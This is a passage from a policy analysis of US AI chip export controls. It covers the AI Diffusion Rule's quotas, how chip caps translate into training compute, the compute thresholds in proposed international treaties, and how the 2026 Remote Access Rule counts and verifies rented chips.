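BIS's quarterly steps prevented approved companies from buying their whole allowance in the first month, while a country could buy its whole three-year total that early. The three-year total gives buyers more freedom, though, because a country with one big project can complete it immediately instead of waiting for three yearly portions.

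The agency set figures for three years to give industry predictability, but none beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. It promised to review the numbers annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. As a result, a company planning a data centre in 2026 could not know what it would be allowed to install there in 2028. The company ceilings also stopped growing after the first quarter of 2027, so a firm at its limit would have spent the rest of that year waiting for the agency to set a new one.

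The regulation plainly sets the quota as a single total, counted cumulatively from 2025, but the preamble made the length of the period less clear. In it, BIS wrote that it would add up licences "in a given calendar year". Read literally, that would have allowed 790 million TPP every year, or about 149,700 H100-equivalents over three years, three times the cap.

The starting date is another problem, because chips exported before 2025 did not count, so a country kept its existing stock and received the full quota as well. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the regulation counted licensed chips, so deliveries in the rule's first four months to countries that had previously needed no licence may not have counted, even though, under the preamble, exports count from the effective date in January. A regulator can avoid a rush of deliveries before compliance begins by counting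 every delivery, licensed or not, from the day it announces the cap.

Under an annual limit, a small buyer could acquire about 1,700 H100s in late December and another 1,700 in early January. A rolling limit over any 12 months would prevent this but require slightly more bookkeeping.

### Objections and replies

The sharpest complaints were about how countries were grouped. Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their exclusion from the top group "bitterly", given their support for US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He suspects that BIS applied a second, unofficial test, favoring countries whose export enforcement resembled its own. Such a test would fit BIS's stated concern with diversion but would be hard to explain to allies.

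Malaysia stood to lose most. Harithas cites a projection that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half suited to the latest Nvidia hardware. A full quota of H100s, at 700 watts each, draws 35 megawatts. Even if servers and cooling doubled that, the quota would use only about 4 per cent of the AI-ready capacity, and approved companies would have to fill the rest. The American cloud company Oracle had planned to invest 6.5 billion dollars in Malaysia, and Harithas thought this would probably take Oracle over the 7 per cent share. An Oracle executive attacked the rule in a series of blog posts.

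The approved routes didn't fully resolve these complaints. According to Harithas, large US cloud companies already had most of the required security procedures, while firms in the middle group would have had to build them and often replace Chinese equipment they had bought because it was cheap.

Defenders of the rule replied that it affected few countries, since more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the US and the allied group, and few other countries were serious contenders in AI research. Harithas answers that this understates the damage to countries such as Malaysia, India and the UAE, which had based their plans on future capacity. He adds that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try. I think he is right about the damage, because a limit on growth has to be judged against planned growth. His second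 point is harder to assess because it is a claim about political psychology.

A stronger reply, from BIS's own text, is that the rule placed no new restriction on using advanced models over the internet. A business in a country that had reached its quota could still have bought access to the best American systems. That protects most of the economic benefit of AI, but it doesn't help a government that wants to control its own models. Harithas was thinking of such governments when he predicted that middle-group countries might build their own independent AI technology or turn to openly published models, including Chinese ones. He concedes that alienating these countries might be acceptable if very powerful AI were only two or three years away.

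The rule would also have benefited some countries. Harithas expected those in the Middle East and Central Asia that had needed a licence for any advanced chip to welcome a quota and a small-order exemption. He thought the UAE was well placed to obtain approved status for its companies.

### An end without a test

None of these predictions was tested. After BIS's announcement in May 2025, the rule stayed in the regulations for about 18 months, but BIS neither enforced nor replaced it. No country ever reached its quota under an enforced rule, so nobody knows whether early buyers would have crowded out later ones or whether many companies would have sought approval. Any changes companies made to their plans between January and May 2025 would show only how they reacted to an expected cap.

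The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exemption and the validated status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS returned to choosing countries by name. Morrison Foerster reports that the agency restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients in those five countries with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company in Malaysia would have faced either the country quota or a limit tied to its approved status. It can now receive chips there without a licence if its suppliers file those reports.

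## Choosing the number: what a capped stock of chips can do

A cap is set as an amount of hardware, but regulators impose it because of what people do with the hardware. A regulator choosing the number has to work out how large a model the holder could train with that much hardware, and how much work the holder's finished models could do. The AI Diffusion Rule's country quota of 790 million TPP, or close to 50,000 H100s, is a good test case because BIS also stated what it expected countries to be able to do with that amount.

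### From chips to a training run

The formula for a cluster's total operations (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) also gives the size of the largest training run. Suppose a country puts 50,000 H100s into one cluster and trains a single model for 90 days at 16-bit precision. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and 90 days is 7.78 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation:

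50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A regulator who starts from a training run and wants to know how many chips it takes can turn the formula round:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

On the same assumptions, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s.

### Would the quota have kept countries behind the frontier?

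BIS wrote that the quota would let buyers develop any model short of the frontier. But the same rule treated models above 10^26 operations as sensitive, and developers would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of such models unless they had published them. A country with its full quota in one cluster could have reached 10^26 operations in 58 days. Even a quota filled with GB300s, which use up more TPP for the same 16-bit speed, would have barely passed that threshold in 90 days.

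A model of that size would also have been the largest known at the time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), published a month after the rule, notes that no known model had crossed 10^26. BIS's claim was wrong when compared with the models companies had already released.

BIS probably had the next models in mind, since it described the frontier as constantly advancing. Its ceilings for approved companies lagged the expected frontier cluster by about 12 months. The ceiling for the first quarter of 2026 was 120,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that BIS expected leading developers to need a cluster of about that size in early 2025. In 90 days, such a cluster performs 3.7 × 10^26 operations, 2.4 times as many as the full country quota of chips.

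That expectation was about right. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A country with 50,000 H100s would have needed more than nine months to match it. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. Ansari's doubling every six months is a factor of four a year, at the bottom of that range. If the largest run stood just below 10^26 in January 2025 and grew fivefold a year, it would have passed 1.5 × 10^26 within about three months. Few countries could have bought, installed and connected 50,000 chips that quickly, so in practice a country would have been behind by the time it finished training.

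These estimates are rough. Many developers don't publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from benchmark scores.

BIS's claim looks stronger if several buyers had shared the quota. Five equal buyers would have had about 10,000 H100s each, and each could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, well short of 10^26. A single buyer would have needed 65 per cent of the quota to reach 10^26 in the same time. But BIS set no maximum share for one buyer, so the claim depended on how the market divided the chips. The buyers could also have pooled their clusters. Even if slow links between the sites had halved utilisation to 20 per cent, the combined chips would have reached 10^26 operations in about four months.

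A country could also have had more than the standard amount, because older chips and exempt orders didn't count toward it. A doubled quota would have been enough for 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. BIS could have attached conditions to individual licences, but the quota itself contained no limit on the size of a training run.

### How much the assumptions matter

The calculation above uses round figures for time and utilisation. The next table changes them while keeping the stock at 50,000 H100s.

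| Length of run | Utilisation | Precision | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 16 bits | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 40% | 16 bits | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 50% | 16 bits | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 180 days | 40% | 16 bits | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 40% | 8 bits | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 180 days | 50% | 8 bits | 7.7 × 10^26 |

The last result is ten times the first because the time is tripled, utilisation is two thirds higher and the chip's speed is doubled (3 × 1.67 × 2 = 10). None of these changes is extreme. A regulator who wants to keep every run under 10^26 would set the cap at 65,000 H100s under the first row's assumptions, and at 6,500 under the last row's.

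Time is the hardest of these to predict, because the holder chooses it. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A company that can keep buying chips has a good reason not to train for too long, since a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods may finish with a better model. A capped holder can't add chips to make a run larger, so its most obvious alternative is to train for longer. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that capped holders will train for the same 90 days as the market leaders.

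Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume 50 per cent utilisation at 8-bit precision, which they call "realistic but optimistic", in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. A regulator needs to know what a competent holder of the chips could achieve, so a figure that is optimistic from the developer's point of view is the cautious choice.

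Precision affects both how fast a chip performs operations and how a regulator counts them, since an 8-bit operation could arguably count for less than a 16-bit one. For each run, Scher and colleagues take the higher of the raw number of operations in the format the developer used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. An 8-bit run therefore counts in full, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to shorter numbers.

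### A small stock over a long time

A cap on chips does not limit how long they run, so even a small stock can eventually perform a very large number of operations. Under BIS's small-order exemption, one buyer could import 1,700 H100s in a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 12 months, about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would pass 10^26 in just under five years.

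BIS's view that such orders were too small for the most advanced models is reasonable for a training run of a few months. But less advanced models can still be very good. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s could do that much computation in 52 days.

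A single five-year training run would make little sense, because chips fail and the method would be out of date before the model was finished. But the holder of the chips could keep adding training to an existing model. A regulator who limits the total for each model therefore needs rules for which compute counts toward it. BIS counted later training, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025), which proposes international limits on advanced AI, does the same. It also adds a larger model's training compute to the total of a smaller model trained on its outputs.

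A stock cap avoids this accounting. A regulator that also wants to limit total operations would naturally add a budget of chip-hours. Fifty thousand H100s running for 90 days use 108 million H100-hours. A budget of that size would limit the holder to the same 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, whether it used all 50,000 chips for 90 days or 5,000 for 900. The regulator would then have to monitor how long the chips ran, which is considerably harder than counting imports.

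### Running finished models

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, states that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training can run on only a few. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about 1 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them could just hold such a model. Sixteen, or two standard servers, have 1,280 GB, which leaves some room for users' conversations.

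Based on memory alone, 50,000 H100s could hold about 3,100 copies of the model. H200s have more memory, so eight of them could hold a copy, though with less room to spare. By using H200s instead, a country could double its number of copies to about 6,200 without using any more of its quota.

The number of copies is only a rough guide to output, because each copy serves many users at once. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token it writes. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 74 billion operations. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so suppose they achieve 5 per cent of their 8-bit peak:

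50,000 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.05 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 67 million tokens per second

If each user receives 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, the quota supports about 1.3 million conversations at once. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the true percentage depends on the software and the length of the conversations. At 2 per cent the quota supports about half a million conversations, and at 10 per cent it supports 2.7 million.

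This would be enough for a substantial public service in most countries, and far more than a malicious user needs, since one copy may be enough. If someone has already published or stolen a dangerous model, only a cap below about 16 H100s would keep a holder from running a 1 TB model at reasonable speed. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of dangerous models is much easier than controlling their use afterwards.

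A cap on chips can still limit how many copies a holder runs at once. This matters if the danger comes from the number of copies, such as thousands looking for weaknesses in computer networks. Barnett worries particularly about models that can automate AI research, because they could speed up progress just by running. Aguirre proposes a separate limit of 10^20 operations per second on running an AI system. The peak speed of 50,000 H100s is 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 9.9 × 10^19 at 8 bits, so a holder with the whole quota could run one system just under Aguirre's limit at 8 bits.

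### Experiments

The 1.5 × 10^26 figure also assumes that the holder uses every chip for one model, which commercial developers don't do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. Other AI companies show the same pattern.

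Suppose a capped country used its chips in a similar way, with half for research and a third of that half for final training runs (the third is illustrative). Over a full year, 50,000 H100s perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. One sixth of that is 1.0 × 10^26, enough for one run a year at BIS's 10^26 threshold. A country that copied published methods and served few users could do several. How a country plans to use its chips can therefore matter as much as utilisation or precision, and a regulator is unlikely to know those plans in advance.

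Unlike a cap on chips, a threshold for each training run limits the size of runs but not their number. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If all of it ran at 40 per cent utilisation, OpenAI could complete about 60 runs of 10^24 operations a day. A rule that banned larger runs would still let it conduct thousands of smaller experiments and serve as many users as before. A cap on its chips would force it to choose between experiments, users and a large final run. That is an advantage for a regulator who wants to slow research, but mostly a disadvantage for one who wants to prevent a single dangerous model without disturbing anything else.

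### The numbers in proposed treaties

Most proposals for international limits on AI start from the size of a training run. Even the sizes they would ban differ by a factor of a thousand.

Scher and colleagues propose some of the lowest limits. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Groups of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory would have to be in monitored facilities. This last rule limits only the size of unmonitored clusters, so a country could still own millions of chips if inspectors had access to them.

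They give several reasons for these figures:

- They set the ban at 10^24 because they expect models below that size to be safe with current methods, and because they want a buffer against better ones. The limit is slightly below DeepSeek-V3, so it would already have prohibited some of the models that companies were training in 2025.
- Monitoring starts at 10^22 because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. Watching the range between 10^22 and 10^24 would also tell inspectors whether methods were improving despite a ban on research.
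- A set of 16 H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so very few individuals own one. With 8-bit training and 50 per cent utilisation, it takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They considered smaller clusters too hard to find, although they might eventually lower the limit to eight.

The proposal also includes a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they may be able to stop people from making large improvements to them.

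The figure of 10^24 predates this draft. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning systems above it and regulating those above 10^21. *Taking control* (2023) defends 10^24 on the grounds that the vast majority of AI development needs much less and that experts believed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work) might arrive very soon. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Trager and colleagues also suggested 10^24, while the campaign group PauseAI preferred 10^25.

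*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^25 as a common figure in regulatory proposals. A comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists 10^25 as the 2025 paper's own limit.

At the other end, Aguirre would stop training at 10^27 FLOP and require registration in the US above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others, would set the same ban and require licences above 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *A Narrow Path* also limits the speed of a system to 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher.

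This table converts the thresholds into chips, using 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it refers to | H100s for a 90-day run | Time with 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 8 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban (Scher and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil) | 325 | 14 hours |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 970 | 42 hours |
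| 10^25 | EU duties; registration or licence (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) | 3,250 | 6 days |
| 10^26 | US licence for exporting weights (BIS) | 32,500 | 58 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 162,000 | 9.6 months |
| 10^27 | Ban (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) | 325,000 | 19 months |

A country with the US quota could exceed the threshold of the strictest proposed ban in less than a day. An approved company at its 2027 ceiling of 320,000 H100-equivalents could almost reach the threshold of the loosest proposed ban in 90 days.

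### Why the numbers differ

Fear of more extreme dangers only partly explains why some limits are lower than others. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and to stop before AI can automate AI research. BIS was concerned with lesser dangers, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and drew its line a hundred times higher. But Aguirre also wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence, and his limit is a thousand times that of Scher and colleagues.

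Much of the difference comes from safety margins. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they accept a limit below what existing models used. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 is twice the estimate for Grok 4, so it would have allowed every training run known in mid-2025. A limit that high would be easier to negotiate, but it gives much less protection if the dangerous level turns out to be lower.

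Practicality also influenced the numbers. BIS admitted that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had already "shown concerning capabilities", but it declined to control their weights because copies were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The US threshold therefore marks roughly where the government thought controls could still make a difference, and the danger may start below it.

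The larger problem is that there is no agreed way to convert compute into risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but say that no one can confidently predict this before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute an indirect proxy for risk, but prefer it to tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because tests can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* compares thresholds above, at and below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier allows models with abilities that are hard to predict, one at the frontier may already allow models with dangerous abilities, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden harmless work. When the paper was published in March 2025, it put these thresholds at 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24, respectively.

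All three limits are now probably far below the largest training runs. If training compute has kept growing four- to sixfold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs by October 2026 would be between about 3 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be too high, because Grok 4 was the largest known run and could have been ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI's hardware estimates suggest that OpenAI could have reached 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with less than a fifth of the computing power it used at the end of 2025, if it could have used those chips together. So even Aguirre's limit, which once exceeded the training compute of every known model, would probably constrain the leading developers today.

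### Choosing a margin for a stock cap

A regulator who disagrees with Scher and colleagues about the 10^24 threshold can still use their method. They chose a training run to prevent, then looked for a stock of chips small enough to make that run impractically long. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24, even with 8-bit training and good utilisation. The same margin for BIS's 10^26 threshold would have meant a cap of 1,600 H100s, but the actual country quota was 31 times that.

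On the assumptions used earlier, 1,600 H100s could hold only about 100 copies of a 1 TB model and serve around 43,000 conversations at once, which is very little for a country the size of India. A cap on chip stock alone doesn't distinguish training from ordinary use, so a cap low enough to rule out a dangerous training run may also prevent a country from running its own AI services. Scher and colleagues avoid this by allowing larger clusters wherever inspectors can check how the chips are used. A regulator without inspectors has to decide how much of the safety margin to give up to allow ordinary use.

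## Counting chips against the cap

Anyone who enforces a cap has to know how much computing power a holder has today, and chips arrive, move and break all the time. The accounts work like a warehouse's stock book:

closing balance = opening balance + chips received − chips sent elsewhere − chips retired

The opening balance is probably the hardest entry, because it requires a census of hardware that owners bought before anyone asked them to register it. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this by starting every country at zero. Invoices and customs records can document additions. A transfer must be recorded in both countries' accounts, or a chip that leaves one may never appear in the other. For this reason, BIS planned to require 60 days' notice before companies with universal validated status moved chips between countries. Removing a retired chip from the count requires proof that it is permanently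 out of use. The regulator also needs evidence of where the remaining chips are, since a serial number doesn't show which country a chip is in.

### Shipments or working chips

The simplest method is to add up deliveries and ignore everything that happens afterwards. BIS did roughly this under the Diffusion Rule, where licences counted against each country's quota. Under its January 2026 H200 rule, BIS also counts shipments, comparing the volume sent to China with the volume sent to US customers.

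The other method is to count the installed base, meaning the chips a holder has in operation. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) used the phrase "cumulative installed base" for what approved data centres could build up under the Diffusion Rule, so the rule seems to have mixed the two methods.

They diverge as soon as a chip breaks. Suppose a country fills its cap by receiving 50,000 H100s on the first day, and 5 per cent of the working chips fail permanently each year. The last two columns show how many new chips it could import if it had not yet replaced any.

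| End of year | Chips still working | Room under a shipment count | Room under an installed-base count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 45,125 | 0 | 4,875 |
| 3 | 42,869 | 0 | 7,131 |

After three years under a shipment count, the country has used up its quota but has only about 43,000 working chips. The 5 per cent annual failure rate is only an assumption, and operators seldom publish how many chips they scrap. At 2 per cent a year, about 47,100 chips would still work, and at 10 per cent, about 36,500. Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, and over a longer period this may remove more hardware than breakage does.

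A shipment count needs only sales documents, and its errors make the cap stricter, which some regulators will like. But the number of working chips the holder is allowed shrinks every year, at a rate nobody chose. An installed-base count keeps the allowance at 50,000 working chips. If the country replaces 2,500 dead chips a year, suppliers will have shipped 57,500 by the end of the third year, and somebody has to confirm that 7,500 of them no longer work.

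A regulator could avoid that job by writing off a flat 5 per cent of a holder's chips each year without asking for proof. But if the true failure rate were 2 per cent, a holder that imported 2,500 chips every year would have about 54,400 working chips after three years, 9 per cent above the cap. It would be safer to release quota only when the owner hands over the dead chip or an inspector watches its destruction. A careful regulator would also count usable chips in storage, because a technician can install them in a few days.

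### What the Remote Access Rule counts

Both methods count a chip against the country or company that has it. The Remote Access Rule instead counts the computing power that a data centre makes available to particular customers. The rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s) to or for companies from restricted countries. There are 22 restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the centre exceeds, or will exceed, the threshold (National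 Law Review).

Crossing the threshold triggers a review. BIS decides applications case by case, with no stated factors, and expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

A Japanese data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the 12 million TPP threshold, while a centre with 1,000 H100s would exceed it by renting all of them to the same company. The rule counts chips separately at each data centre, so it keeps no worldwide total for any customer. The count also falls when a rental contract ends. The threshold therefore limits access at one time rather than accumulation, but a cumulative cap that included rented chips would need the same records.

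Linked data centres count together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Three linked sites that each provide 300 H100s to a Chinese company have a total of 14.2 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the sites were unconnected, each would count separately at 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

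The count continues after delivery because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack. An operator that signs a new Chinese customer may need a licence for chips it installed years ago, and WilmerHale notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn recipients about this requirement, according to National Law Review. But the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

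### Customers, exemptions and the deadline

A count by customer is accurate only if the operator knows who its customers are. A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS added the ownership test so that companies couldn't escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, since otherwise suppliers could avoid duties by not asking questions.

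The checks also extend to customers' customers. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble as covering a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides the company with models. An operator may have to rewrite its contracts to find out whether a customer does any of this.

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and video apps. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates new content.

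The exemption could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire warned on a ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS couldn't tell from a hardware count whether a customer qualifies and would need evidence about the software.

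Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied. Meeting the deadline therefore depends on BIS working quickly, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS's processing times have risen steeply in the last few years.

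### What the text leaves unclear

The rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, but adds that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

The rule is also unclear about whether to add separate customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from one data centre, each has access to 6.3 million TPP and the two together to 12.7 million. Separate totals make more sense if the regulator is worried about one large training run, and a combined total if it is worried about China's overall computing power.

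Law firms also paraphrase the definition of linked data centres differently. Morrison Foerster lists sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or". Under Morrison Foerster's version, two sites that share jobs but keep separate data might not count as linked.

Chips shared over time are even harder to count. Suppose a Chinese company can use 1,000 H100s for six hours a day and other customers have them for the remaining 18. The company has access to 15.8 million TPP at its peak, but averages 4.0 million over the day. Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips that doesn't account for hours, which suggests that every chip counts in full. But "access" doesn't have to mean peak access, and an operator could argue for using the average.

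The problem grows when customers send requests to a model instead of renting particular machines. If 10,000 H100s serve a model and a Chinese company sends 5 per cent of the requests, it uses about 500 chips on average, or 7.9 million TPP. Yet each request might run on any of the 10,000 chips, which total 158 million TPP. A cap could handle both cases by counting chip-hours over a month and dividing by the hours in the month, with a separate limit on peak use so that nobody could rent a huge cluster for a few days. This would require usage logs, which operators keep for billing but regulators don't normally see.

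### The dispute over legal authority

BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations didn't cover selling computing power, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale, which quotes this guidance, thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in the new rule. It adds that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted authority over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and a court might reasonably ask why BIS wanted it if BIS already had that authority.

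BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its argument is strongest when a chip is physically exported and the supplier knows what it is for. Its claim that a new rental contract amounts to a transfer of the chip is easier to challenge. If a court rejected only that claim, BIS could still control new deliveries but would have much less power over chips already in data centres.

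A second dispute is about past deployments. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" from China or another restricted country. BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing sold as a service, so renting compute had appeared lawful.

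The older control can also require a licence for small sites. If a data centre has 600 H100s and rents 400 to a Chinese company, the rented chips total 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But the company has two thirds of the site's compute, so in BIS's reading the supplier would still need a licence.

### Means of checking a count

Customs data are already available and show broad movements of chips. They helped reveal the boom in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. But a customs entry records an arrival, often of a whole server, and doesn't show whether the chips later left or who uses them.

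The Remote Access Rule creates something closer to a registry. Suppliers must file monthly reports, with detailed product information, for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries. From November 2026, these reports could show which chips those owners add, but not how many they already had. A full registry, which would record every chip's sale, move and retirement, is still a proposal. Operators could supply much of the information for it, and National Law Review already advises them to know which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

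Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia had set its partners a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. That would keep Chinese customers below the majority share in BIS's older control. A percentage does not limit the number of chips, however, so Chinese customers could still rent 49,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site.

Electricity use is a good check on large totals but a poor one on individual customers. A full country quota of H100s draws 35 megawatts, which would be hard to hide, especially in Malaysia once data centres there have to disclose their power use. But the 758 H100s needed to cross the 12 million TPP threshold draw only about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with servers and cooling. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a customer could cross the threshold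 using a tenth of such a site's power. Power readings also wouldn't show who rented the chips.

Location checks would time a chip's reply to a signal. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the speed of light, so a chip that replies to a trusted server within four milliseconds, round trip, must be less than 600 kilometres away. That could confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, if the chip can prove its identity, but it wouldn't show who was using the chip. The Remote Access Rule's duties rely on documents from suppliers and operators instead.

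Inspectors could check a registry by sampling. If 5 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Both samples are manageable, even for a list of 50,000 chips. But a sample drawn from a list can't reveal chips that nobody declared. To find those, the inspector would have to compare the list with the site's power use and walk through the building. MIRI's draft treaty would make this kind of monitoring routine, whereas the Remote Access Rule leaves most of the checking to companies that earn money from the customers they have to check.

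### Estimates of rented and diverted chips

Press reports often mix diverted chips with rented ones, which stay in a declared data centre and serve customers elsewhere.

ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. In April, using an older estimation model, it put the share at more than a third, so the result depends heavily on the method. If the count includes only clusters that could train the most advanced AI models, the new estimate is also a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel". For part of the total, it relies on Epoch AI's tracking of data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Those data centres added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, but their tenants are only "likely" Chinese.

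Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could cover most of the known rented compute by visiting these three sites, though the data may be missing smaller and less visible ones.

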